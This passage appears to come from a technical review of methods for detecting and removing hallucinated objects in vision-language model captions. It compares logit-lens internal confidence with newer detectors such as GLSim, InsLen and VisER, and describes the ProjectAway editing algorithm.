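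A high internal score can have several sources, and a detector that reads only its strength cannot separate them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this source confounding. They split the probability of an object's word $o$ with Bayes' rule, where $I$ is the image, $x$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ the caption so far:

$$\log p(o \mid I, x, y_{<t}) = \underbrace{\log p(o \mid x, y_{<t})}_{\text{support from the text}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(I \mid o, x, y_{<t})}{p(I \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{support from the image}}.$$

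The first term can be high because the word follows naturally from the caption. The second can be high because the object would fit the scene, even if it is not in the image.

Their two main examples illustrate these routes. In the first, a caption of a bathroom mentions toothbrushes that are not there. The word fits the context because bathrooms, sinks and toothbrushes often occur together, but its support comes mostly from the caption's earlier words. In the second, a caption mentions a ski in a picture with no skis. The support comes mostly from the image, where poles and the person's movement suggest skiing, but little of it is specific to a ski. VisER, their detector, checks for both problems.

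The caption cannot affect the image tokens, so internal confidence avoids the toothbrush problem to the extent that the caption causes it. In InstructBLIP, though, an instruction that names an object could raise that object's score.

The ski problem remains, because image tokens can reflect which objects usually appear together as well as which objects are in the picture. Patches exchange information in the vision encoder, and each image token in the language model also draws on the tokens before it, which in LLaVA represent patches above it or to its left. The layers that combine these tokens learned from text which words go together. The token for a patch of countertop could therefore give "microwave" some probability because of a stove higher up in the picture, without any influence from the caption.

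It is unclear how often hallucinated objects score high. In the ski example, VisER's measure of object-specific evidence was low, so internal confidence may have been low too. It may also have been high, because VisER's measure includes the logit-lens probabilities summed over all image tokens, and that sum can stay low when a single patch has a high probability, which is enough for high internal confidence. Other examples from the same study include a train suggested by an elevated rail structure and chairs that received moderate visual support from a dining scene.

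The grey-image experiment rules out another source of high scores, a general preference of the logit lens for certain words. With a grey image, LLaVA's image-token readings are the same for every caption, so a word has the same internal confidence wherever it appears. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* found that internal confidence then detected hallucinations no better than chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B, while two attention-based detectors, SVAR and PAS, kept most of their accuracy. Internal confidence therefore depends on the photograph, but the test cannot show whether a high score comes from the object, a look-alike or the rest of the scene.

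A hallucinated object might score high because an image patch resembles it or because the rest of the scene suggests it. To distinguish these explanations, one could take the hallucinated objects with the highest internal confidence, find the patch that produced each score and have people judge whether it resembles the object. If it does not, covering the rest of the scene and recomputing the score would test whether the context was responsible.

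### Errors from the vision encoder

If the vision encoder turns a rolled-up umbrella into a vector like that of a baseball bat, the language model receives that vector, and the logit lens may well decode it as "bat". Internal confidence uses no other information about the picture, so it cannot correct the error.

Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* that uncertain image vectors inside the encoder are a key cause of hallucination. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, rather than from ambiguity or noise in the data. Monte Carlo dropout can estimate it by running a network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. Images whose outputs varied more had higher CHAIR scores and lower POPE scores, and the relationship was statistically significant.

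Monte Carlo dropout is slow, so they use a substitute:

1. Run the image through the encoder and store its vectors.
2. Add slight noise to the image and adjust it step by step to change the encoder's output as much as possible.
3. Measure how far each patch's vector moved in the early layers, and mark the patches that moved most as uncertain.
4. Run the encoder again, but stop the other patches from drawing on the marked ones in the middle layers.

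According to slides from the Intelligent Computational imaging Lab, the comparison used 1,000 dropout runs and 100 steps of noise adjustment. The project page for *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* says the two methods produced closely matching maps and noise adjustment was about five times faster.

Masking the uncertain patches reduced hallucinations in three models, tested on CHAIR and POPE under five decoding strategies. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the method changes only the encoder. It shows that some hallucinations depend on the encoder's output, but not that the encoder misidentified an object. A less certain vector could also give the language model weaker evidence about the image, so that it relies more on learned word patterns.

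The same ambiguity affects an earlier experiment with noisy images. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) found that LLaVA-1.5's answers on POPE got steadily worse as the noise increased. Noise can make the encoder misread the image, but it also removes evidence that would counteract the language model's biases.

*From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) places the main problem later in the process. It attached an object-detection network to the vision encoder of MiniGPT-v2, another vision-language model, to test how well the encoder captures objects, and concluded that a primary cause of hallucination is a mismatch between the visual features and the language model's interpretation of them. Adding the names and positions of detected objects to the prompt also improved the model's answers about which objects were present. That improvement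 alone does not show where the error occurs, because correct labels in the prompt would help wherever the information had been lost.

An error in the encoder, the mapping network or the language model's layers can raise an absent object's internal confidence if it occurs before the readout. Where exactly it occurs matters less.

Uncertainty estimates could help a detector exclude unreliable patches from the maximum. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a related approach for generating text in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding*. They project each image token into the space of words, estimate its epistemic uncertainty and mask the uncertain tokens. However, small or half-hidden real objects may also produce uncertain tokens, and excluding those would cause more false alarms. The detector would also miss tokens that are stable but wrong, such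 as a patch that the encoder consistently represents as a bat.

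## Detectors that change or add to the readout

A single image patch that decodes to the wrong word can give an absent object high internal confidence and so hide a hallucination. Several detectors published since 2025 use other internal signals from the model. Some compare hidden states directly, without decoding them into words. Others decode the instruction tokens, track attention, or compare the support a word gets from the image with the support it gets from the caption.

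### Comparing hidden states instead of decoding words

Contextual Lens does not use the unembedding matrix. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) argue that the matrix can show whether a word fits a patch but not what the word refers to. In their example, a model wrongly answers "green" to a question about hair, in a picture where the jacket is green. Because the logit lens detects green in the image, it does not flag the answer as wrong.

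A word's hidden state in the model's answer also carries information from the question and the preceding text. Contextual Lens takes the average hidden state $\bar h$ of the answer's tokens at one layer and compares it with every image token at another layer:

$$s_{\text{CL}} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \cos\big(\bar h_{l_T},\, h_{l_I}(k_i)\big).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A low maximum means no part of the image resembles the answer. Averaging over the tokens also avoids having to choose a single token from a longer name.

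Phukan and colleagues tested the score on HQH, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about images, with 500 for each type of error. They chose the two layers using half of the questions of each type and tested on the other half. The table gives the mAP in percent for Qwen2-VL-7B, and the chance column gives the mAP of a random ranking.

| Question type | Chance | Logit lens | Output probability | Contextual Lens |
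|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 60.4 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Attribute | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 91.1 |
| Comparison | 54.8 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 68.5 |
| Count | 80.4 | 86.0 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| Environment | 60.0 | 46.5 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| Relation | 59.2 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Text in the image | 74.0 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 87.1 |

The logit lens is close to chance on attributes, comparisons and relations. It does somewhat better on actions and on text in the image, and Phukan and colleagues attribute its remaining weakness there to answers with several tokens. Contextual Lens leads in every category except counting, where the answer is a number that has little in common with any patch. In one example, the similarity was 0.891 for the answer "3" and 0.892 for "2".

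The advantage is less clear on the second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, where Contextual Lens beat output probability on three question types, tied on relations and lost on the other three. Each test had only 250 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

The comparison leaves out HQH's object-existence questions, which are closest to what internal confidence was designed for. Later studies adapted Contextual Lens to captions by using the hidden state of the object's word instead of the average hidden state of the answer. This version does better than internal confidence on some models and worse on others.

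### Using the logit lens only to find patches

*GLSim* keeps the logit lens but uses it only to locate an object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score has four steps.

1. At the last layer, find the 32 image tokens that give the object's word the highest probability. Call this set $\mathcal{I}(o)$.
2. Compute the average cosine similarity between these tokens and the hidden state of the object's word in the caption, taken from layer 31. This is the local score.
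3. Compute the similarity between the word's hidden state and that of the prompt's last token, $q$. This is the global score.
4. Combine the two, giving the global score a weight $w$ of 0.6.

$$s_{\text{GLSim}}(o) = w \cos\big(h_l(q), h_{l'}(o)\big) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}(o)} \cos\big(h_l(k_i), h_{l'}(o)\big)$$

The prompt's last token comes after the whole image and the instruction, so its hidden state summarizes the scene. The global and local scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. In a picture of a birthday party, the global score was high for a hallucinated dining table because tables are common at parties, but the local score was low. In a picture of a motorcycle, the local score was high for a hallucinated handbag, probably because the leather seat looked like one, but the global score was low.

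The ablation below gives the AUROC in percent on COCO captions.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 72.9 | 69.1 |
| Local score, best patch only | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Local score, several patches | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Global score | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Both, best patch only | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Both, several patches | 83.7 | 83.0 |

Replacing the probability with a similarity added 3.6 points on LLaVA, even with a single patch. Using 32 patches added another 2.3. The global score, which does not decode anything, did better alone than any of the local versions, which means that much of the accuracy does not come from the logit lens.

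The logit lens was still the best way to choose patches. On LLaVA, the local score reached 78.8% with patches chosen by the logit lens, 76.2% with patches chosen by cosine similarity and 66.3% with the most attended patches. Weighting each patch by its logit-lens probability lowered the score to 75.8%, so the probabilities seem to rank patches well but to be less useful as weights.

*GLSim* also includes a test that seems to contradict the HQH results. GPT-4o labelled wrong attributes and relations in captions of 500 COCO images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, internal confidence reached an AUROC of 74.2% on attributes, within about three points of GLSim, and 69.4% on relations, within about one point. However, the test averaged each score over a whole phrase, such as "a red car". If the picture has no car, the phrase can score low because of "car", whatever the score for "red", so some of that accuracy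 may come from detecting absent objects.

### Reading the instruction tokens

Lai and colleagues apply the logit lens to the tokens of an instruction such as "Please describe the image in detail." In LLaVA, the instruction comes after the image, so each of its tokens can draw on every image patch. These tokens mostly decode to words related to the instruction, but they also give some probability to things in the image. In one example, they favoured "people", "snow" and "ski", which were all in the image, and gave little probability to "bag", a hallucinated object that the image tokens had supported.

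Their calibration factor is the highest probability of the object's word at any instruction token:

$$f_o = \max_{1 \le j \le M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U z_j / 10\big)_o .$$

Here $z_j$ is the hidden state of the $j$-th instruction token at the second-to-last layer, and $M$ is the number of instruction tokens. Dividing by 10 makes the instruction's words less dominant. The researchers then multiply an existing score by $f_o$, which for internal confidence gives $c_o \cdot f_o$.

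In an invented example, "ski" has an internal confidence of 0.3 and a factor of 0.000008, while "bag" has 0.5 and 0.000001. Internal confidence alone ranks "bag" higher, but multiplying by the factor reverses the order, giving 0.0000024 for "ski" and 0.0000005 for "bag". Multiplication also removes the need to put internal confidence and the factor on a common scale.

The table gives the AUROC in percent on COCO captions.

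| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| Factor $f_o$ alone | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Internal confidence × $f_o$ | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) × $f_o$ | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Complete detector (InsLen) | 86.9 | 81.0 |

The factor improves detection with internal confidence by about 10 points on LLaVA and 11 on Qwen3-VL. On its own, it detects hallucinated objects better than internal confidence does, although Lai and colleagues describe it as a correction for misleading image tokens. Adding the image tokens' readings improves on the factor alone by 3.5 points on LLaVA and 1.8 on Qwen3-VL. Most of the useful information seems to be in the instruction tokens, particularly on Qwen3-VL.

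The complete detector, the Instruction Lens Score or InsLen, has two halves:

$$s_{\text{Ins}}(o) = 0.4\, f_o\, s_{\text{local}}(o) + 0.6\, \bar p_o \left(2 - \frac{\lVert h(o) - \bar z \rVert}{\lVert h(o) \rVert}\right).$$

The first half multiplies GLSim's local score by the factor. InsLen computes the second half from the four instruction tokens that give the object's word the highest probability. $\bar z$ is their average hidden state and $\bar p_o$ is the average probability they give the word. The fraction measures how far the word's hidden state in the caption, $h(o)$, lies from $\bar z$. The second half is meant for objects that look alike up close, such as a spoon and a knife of the same silver metal, which individual patches do little to distinguish.

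Each half works on its own. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first reaches 84.3% and the second 82.7%, compared with 86.9% together. They also overlap, since removing $f_o$ from the complete detector lowers the score by only 1.5 points on LLaVA and 1.0 on Qwen3-VL. The standard deviations over three samples were 1.2 and 1.4 points, so the contribution of $f_o$ to the complete detector is uncertain, although it clearly improves internal confidence.

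In InstructBLIP, the image tokens are more informative than the instruction tokens, with an AUROC of 80% compared with 72%. Lai and colleagues suggest that the language model's later processing loses some of what the Q-Former has already filtered.

The wording of the prompt also affects the detector's results on LLaVA. The detector reached 89.3% with longer instructions and 85.6% with shorter ones of the same meaning, perhaps because the image can influence more tokens in a longer instruction. The captions also changed, and 25.5% of their objects were hallucinated with the long instructions, compared with 21.9% with the short ones. On Qwen3-VL, the detector's results stayed between 80.7% and 81.3%.

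Decoding the instruction tokens does not solve the naming problem, because they can encode a synonym of the word in the caption. The detector then misses some of the evidence for a real object.

### Comparing support from the image and from the caption

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues designed VisER to test where the support for a word comes from. It combines two scores, visual evidence (VE) and visual reliance (VR).

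VE starts from the same idea as GLSim's global score, the similarity between the object's word and the prompt's last token. It multiplies this by a gate $g(o)$, the word's summed logit-lens probability after scaling and a sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{VE}(o) = \cos\big(h(q), h(o)\big) \cdot g(o).$$

The gate lowers the score of an object that suits the scene but that no image token decodes to.

VR compares two kinds of support:

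$$\mathrm{VR}(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}(o)}{S_{\text{img}}(o) + S_{\text{text}}(o)}.$$

$S_{\text{img}}$ is the average similarity between the object's word and the image tokens, with more weight on tokens that decode to the word. $S_{\text{text}}$ is the average similarity between the word's input embedding and those of the ten most similar earlier words in the caption. A VR above one half means the image supports the word more than the caption does.

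For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the final score is $0.4\,\mathrm{VE} + 0.6\,\mathrm{VR}$. On COCO, similarity to the prompt's last token alone had an AUROC of 72.3%, and the gate raised it to 83.9%. VR alone reached 78.2%, and the complete detector reached 86.2%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the gate raised the similarity score's AUROC from 65.2% to 80.0%. The gate's sum of logit-lens probabilities thus substantially improves a score that only measures whether an object suits the scene.

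#### Blank images and shuffled patches

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the image by recomputing them with a blank image, with the image's patches in random order, and without the support from the caption. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Condition | VE, 7B | VR, 7B | VisER, 7B | VisER, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 | 78.2 | 86.2 | 83.8 |
| Blank image | 67.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
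| Shuffled patches | 74.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
| No caption support | 83.9 | 50.0 | 83.9 | 80.0 |

Replacing the image with a blank one lowers VisER's AUROC by 15 points on the 7B model and 22 on the 13B model, so VisER does use the image. But its AUROC on the 7B model is still 71.4%, which preserves about three fifths of its original margin over chance. Internal confidence alone fell to chance in a similar test with a grey image on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

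The remaining accuracy must come from the text, and word order is a likely source. Objects that come late in a caption are hallucinated more often. A later object also has more earlier words to compare with, and once there are ten, adding more can only raise the average similarity of the ten closest or leave it unchanged. $S_{\text{text}}$ therefore tends to be larger for later objects, which lowers their VR even without an image.

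Shuffling the patches keeps the colours and small details but breaks up anything larger than a patch. It lowers VisER's AUROC by about 8 points on the 7B model and 9 on the 13B model, so VisER depends partly on how the picture is arranged.

The drop to 50% in the last row follows from the formula, so it is little evidence about the method. Without caption support, $S_{\text{text}}$ is zero and VR is about 1 for every object, so VR cannot rank them.

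#### Asking the model directly

A simpler way to check whether an object is in the image is to ask the model, for example, "Is there a bench in the image?" Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared this with VisER on objects from the captions of 3,000 images. They kept all the hallucinated objects and an equal number of real ones, 2,495 of each for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

VisER was right for 78.7% of the objects, compared with 67.8% for the question. It took 2.36 seconds to verify the objects, compared with 3.19. The published figures also allow a calculation of the two kinds of error:

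| Method | Hallucinated objects caught | Real objects wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 39% | 3.5% |
| VisER | 82% | 25% |

When asked directly whether an object is present, the model rarely rejects a real object but accepts most hallucinated ones. VisER catches twice as many hallucinations but also rejects seven times as many real objects. Only about 22% of object mentions in ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B captions are hallucinated. If the error rates stayed the same at that proportion, direct questioning would be correct for 84% of mentions and VisER for 77%.

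VisER's threshold is adjustable, so it would be fairer to compare the two methods at the same false-alarm rate. If VisER's scores follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 86.2%, a threshold that rejects 3.5% of real objects would catch about 39% of hallucinated ones, the same as the direct question. On this estimate, VisER's advantages are that it takes less time and lets a user choose how cautious it should be, while the direct question works with closed models.

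*GLSim* reports a similar test on captions with their natural mix of objects. With real objects as the positive class, GLSim reached an F1 score of 89.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the direct question 87.8%. By the paper's counts, 78% of the objects are real, so a detector that accepted every object would have an F1 of about 88%. The difference in speed is clearer, with GLSim taking 1.6 seconds per image and the direct question 8.1.

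### Attention, guesses across layers and training

Other detectors use attention weights. SVAR, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio, adds up the attention that an object's word pays to the image in layers 5 to 18:

$$s_{\text{SVAR}}(o) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{l,h}(o, k_i).$$

$A_{l,h}(o, k_i)$ is the weight that attention head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to image token $k_i$ when it processes the object's word, and $H$ is the number of heads. More attention to the image counts as evidence that the object is real.

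PAS, the Prelim Attention Score, measures the attention paid to the part of the caption that the model has already written:

$$s_{\text{PAS}}(o) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,H}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j<t} A_{l,h}(o, y_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers it reads, $t$ is the position of the object's word and $y_j$ are the earlier words. The minus sign gives a low score to a word that relies heavily on the caption.

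PAS and SVAR would rank objects identically if they used the same layers and all the attention went to either the image or the caption, because the weights of one attention head at one position add up to 1. In practice, some attention also goes to the prompt, and the results differ widely. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test, PAS beat SVAR by 8 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 20 on Shikra, while SVAR beat PAS by 5 on MiniGPT-4.

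PAS probably also benefits from word position. As the caption grows, the model has more caption words to attend to, so its attention to the caption is likely to be higher for objects mentioned later, whether or not they are real.

EAZY is based on the idea that a few misleading image tokens cause many hallucinations. It finds the few tokens that draw the most attention from the word for an object, suppresses them and has the model write the answer again. If the new answer leaves out the object, EAZY labels it hallucinated. But overwriting about 33 tokens also made LLaVA stop mentioning small real objects in most cases, so EAZY may label those as hallucinated too. Lai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 68.1% for EAZY on LLaVA-1.5-7B. EAZY took 3.9 seconds, more than twice as long as the model took to write the original answer, while InsLen took 0.1 seconds.

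The Overthinking Score tracks the model's object predictions across layers. Internal confidence doesn't reflect how a reading develops, so a word that reaches 0.6 at one layer and then fades has the same internal confidence as a word that rises steadily to 0.6. Tracking the predictions could separate the two. Neither of the two comparisons from 2026 includes the Overthinking Score.

Logit Lens Loss, also from 2026, changes the model's training to make image tokens easier to decode, which ordinary training does not directly reward. This could reduce false alarms for real objects whose tokens encode them in a form the lens misses. It would help less with a patch that only looks like a phone, because making the token easier to decode could also make the wrong word more probable. It also requires further training for each model, which internal confidence was designed to avoid.

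### How the detectors compare

Lai et al. and Hasanebrahimi et al. each reran the older detectors alongside their own. The table gives the AUROC in percent on COCO captions. The last column shows each group's own detector, InsLen for Lai et al. and VisER for Hasanebrahimi et al.

| Study | Model | Internal confidence | Contextual Lens | GLSim | SVAR | PAS | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
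| Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.5 | 70.8 | 83.2 | 74.0 | – | 86.9 |
| | InstructBLIP-7B | 81.6 | 73.9 | 82.4 | 77.6 | – | 85.5 |
| | mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 65.1 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 70.4 | – | 75.1 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.9 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 73.1 | – | 82.4 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7 | 63.4 | 73.3 | 75.4 | – | 81.0 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.9 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
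| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.3 | 76.4 | 81.5 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.0 | 59.2 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 81.4 |
| | InstructBLIP-7B | 84.6 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.0 | 85.7 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 85.9 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| | InternVL3-8B | 66.6 | 77.2 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| | Shikra-7B | 68.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 59.7 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.8 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 80.1 |

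The new detector comes first in every row, as GLSim does on all nine models in its own paper. The order of the older methods depends on the model, and each of the five is the best of them in at least one row. Internal confidence leads the older methods on LLaVA-NeXT and on one of the two tests of InstructBLIP. (Lai and colleagues call GLSim the strongest baseline on Qwen3-VL, but SVAR is two points higher in their table.)

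Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured a lower AUROC for GLSim than the original paper reported on seven of the eight models that both tested. The AUROC was 8.0 points lower on Shikra (75.0% against 83.0%) and 6.3 points lower on MiniGPT-4 (80.7% against 87.0%). GLSim's original figures on these two models are higher than VisER's. The original test used 5,000 images and the later one used 500, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

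The results for Contextual Lens on InternVL3 differ even more, at 65.2% in *GLSim* and 77.2% in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test. For internal confidence on Cambrian-1, Jiang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 83%, while *GLSim* reported 65.4%. These gaps between studies are often larger than a new detector's lead within one study.

The detectors' settings are a likely cause. Detectors that compare hidden states need one layer for the image and another for the text, and GLSim also needs a number of patches and a weight. The GLSim paper chose all of these on a separate validation set for each model. The two later studies used the older detectors' original settings where available, and these may not suit other models. For example, SVAR uses layers 5 to 18 whether the language model has 32 layers or 36.

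A fair comparison would give every detector the same captions, labels, validation images and number of tuning attempts. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe a held-out set of 100 images for scaling VisER's gate, but they do not describe one for choosing the weight they use for LLaVA-1.5-7B. That weight is also the best value in their COCO sweep, so they may have tuned it on the test images. This is less of a concern for InsLen, because Lai and colleagues use a weight of 0.4 although their own sweep peaked at around 0.6.

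A fair comparison would also include the word-position baseline, which none of these papers tests. That baseline reached 83.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B in a separate study, while GLSim, PAS, InsLen and VisER reach between 82% and 87% on the same model. The test sets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the best detectors may add only a few points to a rule that needs no access to the model. However, in LLaVA, neither InsLen's calibration factor nor internal confidence depends on the caption, so their product reaches 83.9% without exploiting word order.

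Some of the leads could also be due to chance. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' 500 InstructBLIP captions contain 1,582 real and 556 hallucinated objects. By the usual formula, the standard error of an AUROC for a sample of that size is about 0.8 points, and VisER leads internal confidence by 1.1 points. LLaVA-NeXT's captions contain only 157 hallucinated objects, which raises the standard error to about 1.5 points. Both detectors score the same objects, so the estimated difference between them is more precise than these figures suggest, but the paper reports no confidence intervals.

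Results also depend on the images and decoding method. On Objects365, InsLen's lead over internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5-7B shrinks from 13.5 points to 5.9. With beam search instead of greedy decoding, GLSim falls from 84.1% to 76.5% on the same model, while PAS stays at 82.3% and VisER drops to 82.6%.

No test has included both InsLen and VisER. The two studies have only two models in common, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, and they used different images. InsLen scored 86.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 85.5% on InstructBLIP, while VisER scored 86.2% and 85.7%.

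## Erasing an object by projecting its direction out of the image tokens

A detector labels an object as real or hallucinated but leaves the caption unchanged. To correct the caption, Jiang and colleagues developed ProjectAway, an algorithm that can make the model stop mentioning a chosen object. It represents the object as a vector, subtracts a multiple of that vector from the image tokens at one layer, and lets the model write the caption again. It needs no training and changes none of the model's weights.

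### The algorithm step by step

ProjectAway needs an image, the name of the object to erase and three settings: a text layer $l^T$, an edit layer $l^I$ and a weight $\alpha$.

1. Run the object's name through the language model on its own, and take the hidden state of its last word piece at layer $l^T$. This vector is the object direction, $t$.
2. Run the image and the prompt through the model as far as layer $l^I$.
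3. For each image token $k_i$, compute the dot product of its hidden state with the object direction, $p_i = h_{l^I}(k_i) \cdot t$.
4. If $p_i$ is positive, subtract the weighted projection from the hidden state. If it is zero or negative, leave the token alone.
5. Run the remaining layers on the edited tokens and write the caption.

Steps 3 and 4 fit into one formula:

$$h'_{l^I}(k_i) = h_{l^I}(k_i) - \alpha\,\frac{\max(p_i, 0)}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t .$$

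The vector $(p_i/\lVert t\rVert^2)\,t$ is the component of the hidden state along $t$. Dividing by $\lVert t\rVert^2$ makes it independent of the length of $t$.

The last word piece is a sensible choice because a language model processes text from left to right. In "hot dog", the hidden state at "dog" already includes information from "hot", so the vector can represent the food rather than the animal. Internal confidence lacks this advantage because it uses the probability of each piece separately.

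The edit changes only the image tokens. The prompt tokens keep the image information they received up to layer $l^I$, and from the next layer on they attend to the edited image tokens.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image token's hidden state is (3, 4) and the object direction is (1, 0). Their dot product is 3, so the hidden state's component along the object direction is (3, 0). A weight of 1 subtracts that component and gives (0, 4). The weight of 3.5 used for LLaVA-1.5 subtracts (10.5, 0) and gives (−7.5, 4).

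| Weight | Edited token | Length | Model that uses this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | (3, 4) | 5.0 | – |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 4.0 | none |
| 1.5 | (−1.5, 4) | 4.3 | InstructBLIP |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | LLaVA-NeXT, Cambrian-1 |
| 3.5 | (−7.5, 4) | 8.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |

The edit multiplies each image token's component along the object direction $t$ by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight. Jiang and colleagues describe this as orthogonalising the tokens, but it makes them perpendicular to $t$ only at weight 1. Any weight above 1 reverses the component's sign. At weight 2 the reversed component is as large as the original, and at 3.5 it is two and a half times as large.

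If a positive component along the "chair" direction makes the model more likely to write "chair", the edited token's large negative component probably makes the word less likely than a token from a patch of empty wall would. The edit may therefore suppress a word even when the image tokens did little to cause it.

The condition in step 4 matters when weights are this large. A second token at (−2, 4) already points away from the object, so ProjectAway leaves it unchanged. Without the condition, a weight of 3.5 would move it to (5, 4) and add the object to that patch. A weight of 1 would only move it to (0, 4).

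How much the edit disturbs a token depends on the angle $\theta$ between the token and the direction. Its length changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \alpha(\alpha - 2)\cos^2\theta}.$$

In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.6 and a weight of 3.5 makes the token 1.7 times as long. With a cosine of 0.1, the same weight would lengthen it by less than 3%. Jiang and colleagues do not report typical angles, so it is unclear how much the edit changes real tokens.

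To erase several objects, they apply the algorithm once for each. The order matters if the directions overlap, as those for "fork" and "spoon" probably do. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the weight is 1. Starting from (3, 4), erasing (1, 0) first and then (0.8, 0.6) gives (−1.92, 2.56). The opposite order gives (−0.84, 1.12). In that case the first step makes the component along (1, 0) negative, so the second step does nothing.

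### Choosing the layers

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers on 500 COCO training images whose captions contained at least one hallucination. They erased all of a caption's hallucinated objects together, then counted the hallucinated objects in the new captions. Both layer settings ran from −1 (the vectors that enter the language model) to 31 (the last of its 32 layers), giving 1,089 combinations. At text layer −1, the pieces of a name have not yet exchanged information, so they averaged the pieces' vectors instead of using only the last one.

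They rejected every combination that lowered the number of real objects in the captions. Among the rest, these settings removed the most hallucinations:

| Model | Edit layer | Text layer | Weight | Fall in hallucinated objects, 500 images | Same, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 21 | 3.5 | 25.7% | 23% |
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 38.5% | 41% |

Luck played at most a small part in the choice of the best of 1,089 combinations on 500 images, because the results in the last column, which come from the larger test described below, are close to the tuning results for both models. But both sets of images come from COCO's training set, and other kinds of pictures might need other settings. For LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, Jiang and colleagues chose edit layer 24, text layer 22 and weight 2 based on a few examples and what had worked on the first two models.

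For LLaVA, the middle layers worked best for both the edit and the object direction, which fits other findings about when the model uses the image. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), which introduced the EAZY detector, found that LLaVA and similar models extract object information mainly in the middle-to-late layers. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that object words drew most on the image in layers 20–27. An edit at layer 19 comes just before that window or at its start, depending on whether the numbering begins at 0 or 1. A much later edit would change the tokens after the model had already extracted information from them.

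### Why most settings fail on InstructBLIP

On InstructBLIP, editing most combinations of layers reduced the number of real objects mentioned, and only edits in the first few layers worked well. Jiang and colleagues write that the reason is not fully understood. They suggest that LLaVA's training may have brought the hidden states of image tokens closer to those of text because it adjusted the language model as well as the mapping network, while InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen. A direction taken from text might therefore match InstructBLIP's image tokens less precisely, so projecting it out might remove other things along with the object.

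There is some evidence against this. Krojer and colleagues also left the language model frozen, and the logit lens still worked in most of their pairings. Internal confidence also separates real from hallucinated objects better on InstructBLIP than on LLaVA-1.5. However, reading a word only requires that it stand out from the others, while a clean edit also requires that the subtracted vector contain little else.

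The number of tokens may matter too. Each of InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens may encode information about several objects, so editing a token to erase one could damage the others. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

### Choosing the weight

Jiang and colleagues kept the best layers fixed and tested different weights on 500 images. As the weight rose, more of the targeted objects disappeared and the total number of hallucinated objects dropped sharply. At high weights the captions became nonsensical, and eventually they contained no recognisable objects, real or hallucinated.

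The hallucination count alone would make this collapse look like an improvement, because a caption that mentions no objects has no hallucinated ones. They therefore accepted only weights that did not reduce the number of real objects mentioned. This check detects lost objects but not clumsy grammar or wrong colours, which CHAIR does not measure.

The tuning rule favours settings at which real objects survive, so their survival in the main test is partly a result of the tuning. But the tuning did not involve erasing real objects, and it did not determine the size of the gap between real and hallucinated objects.

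### Removal when the hallucinations are known

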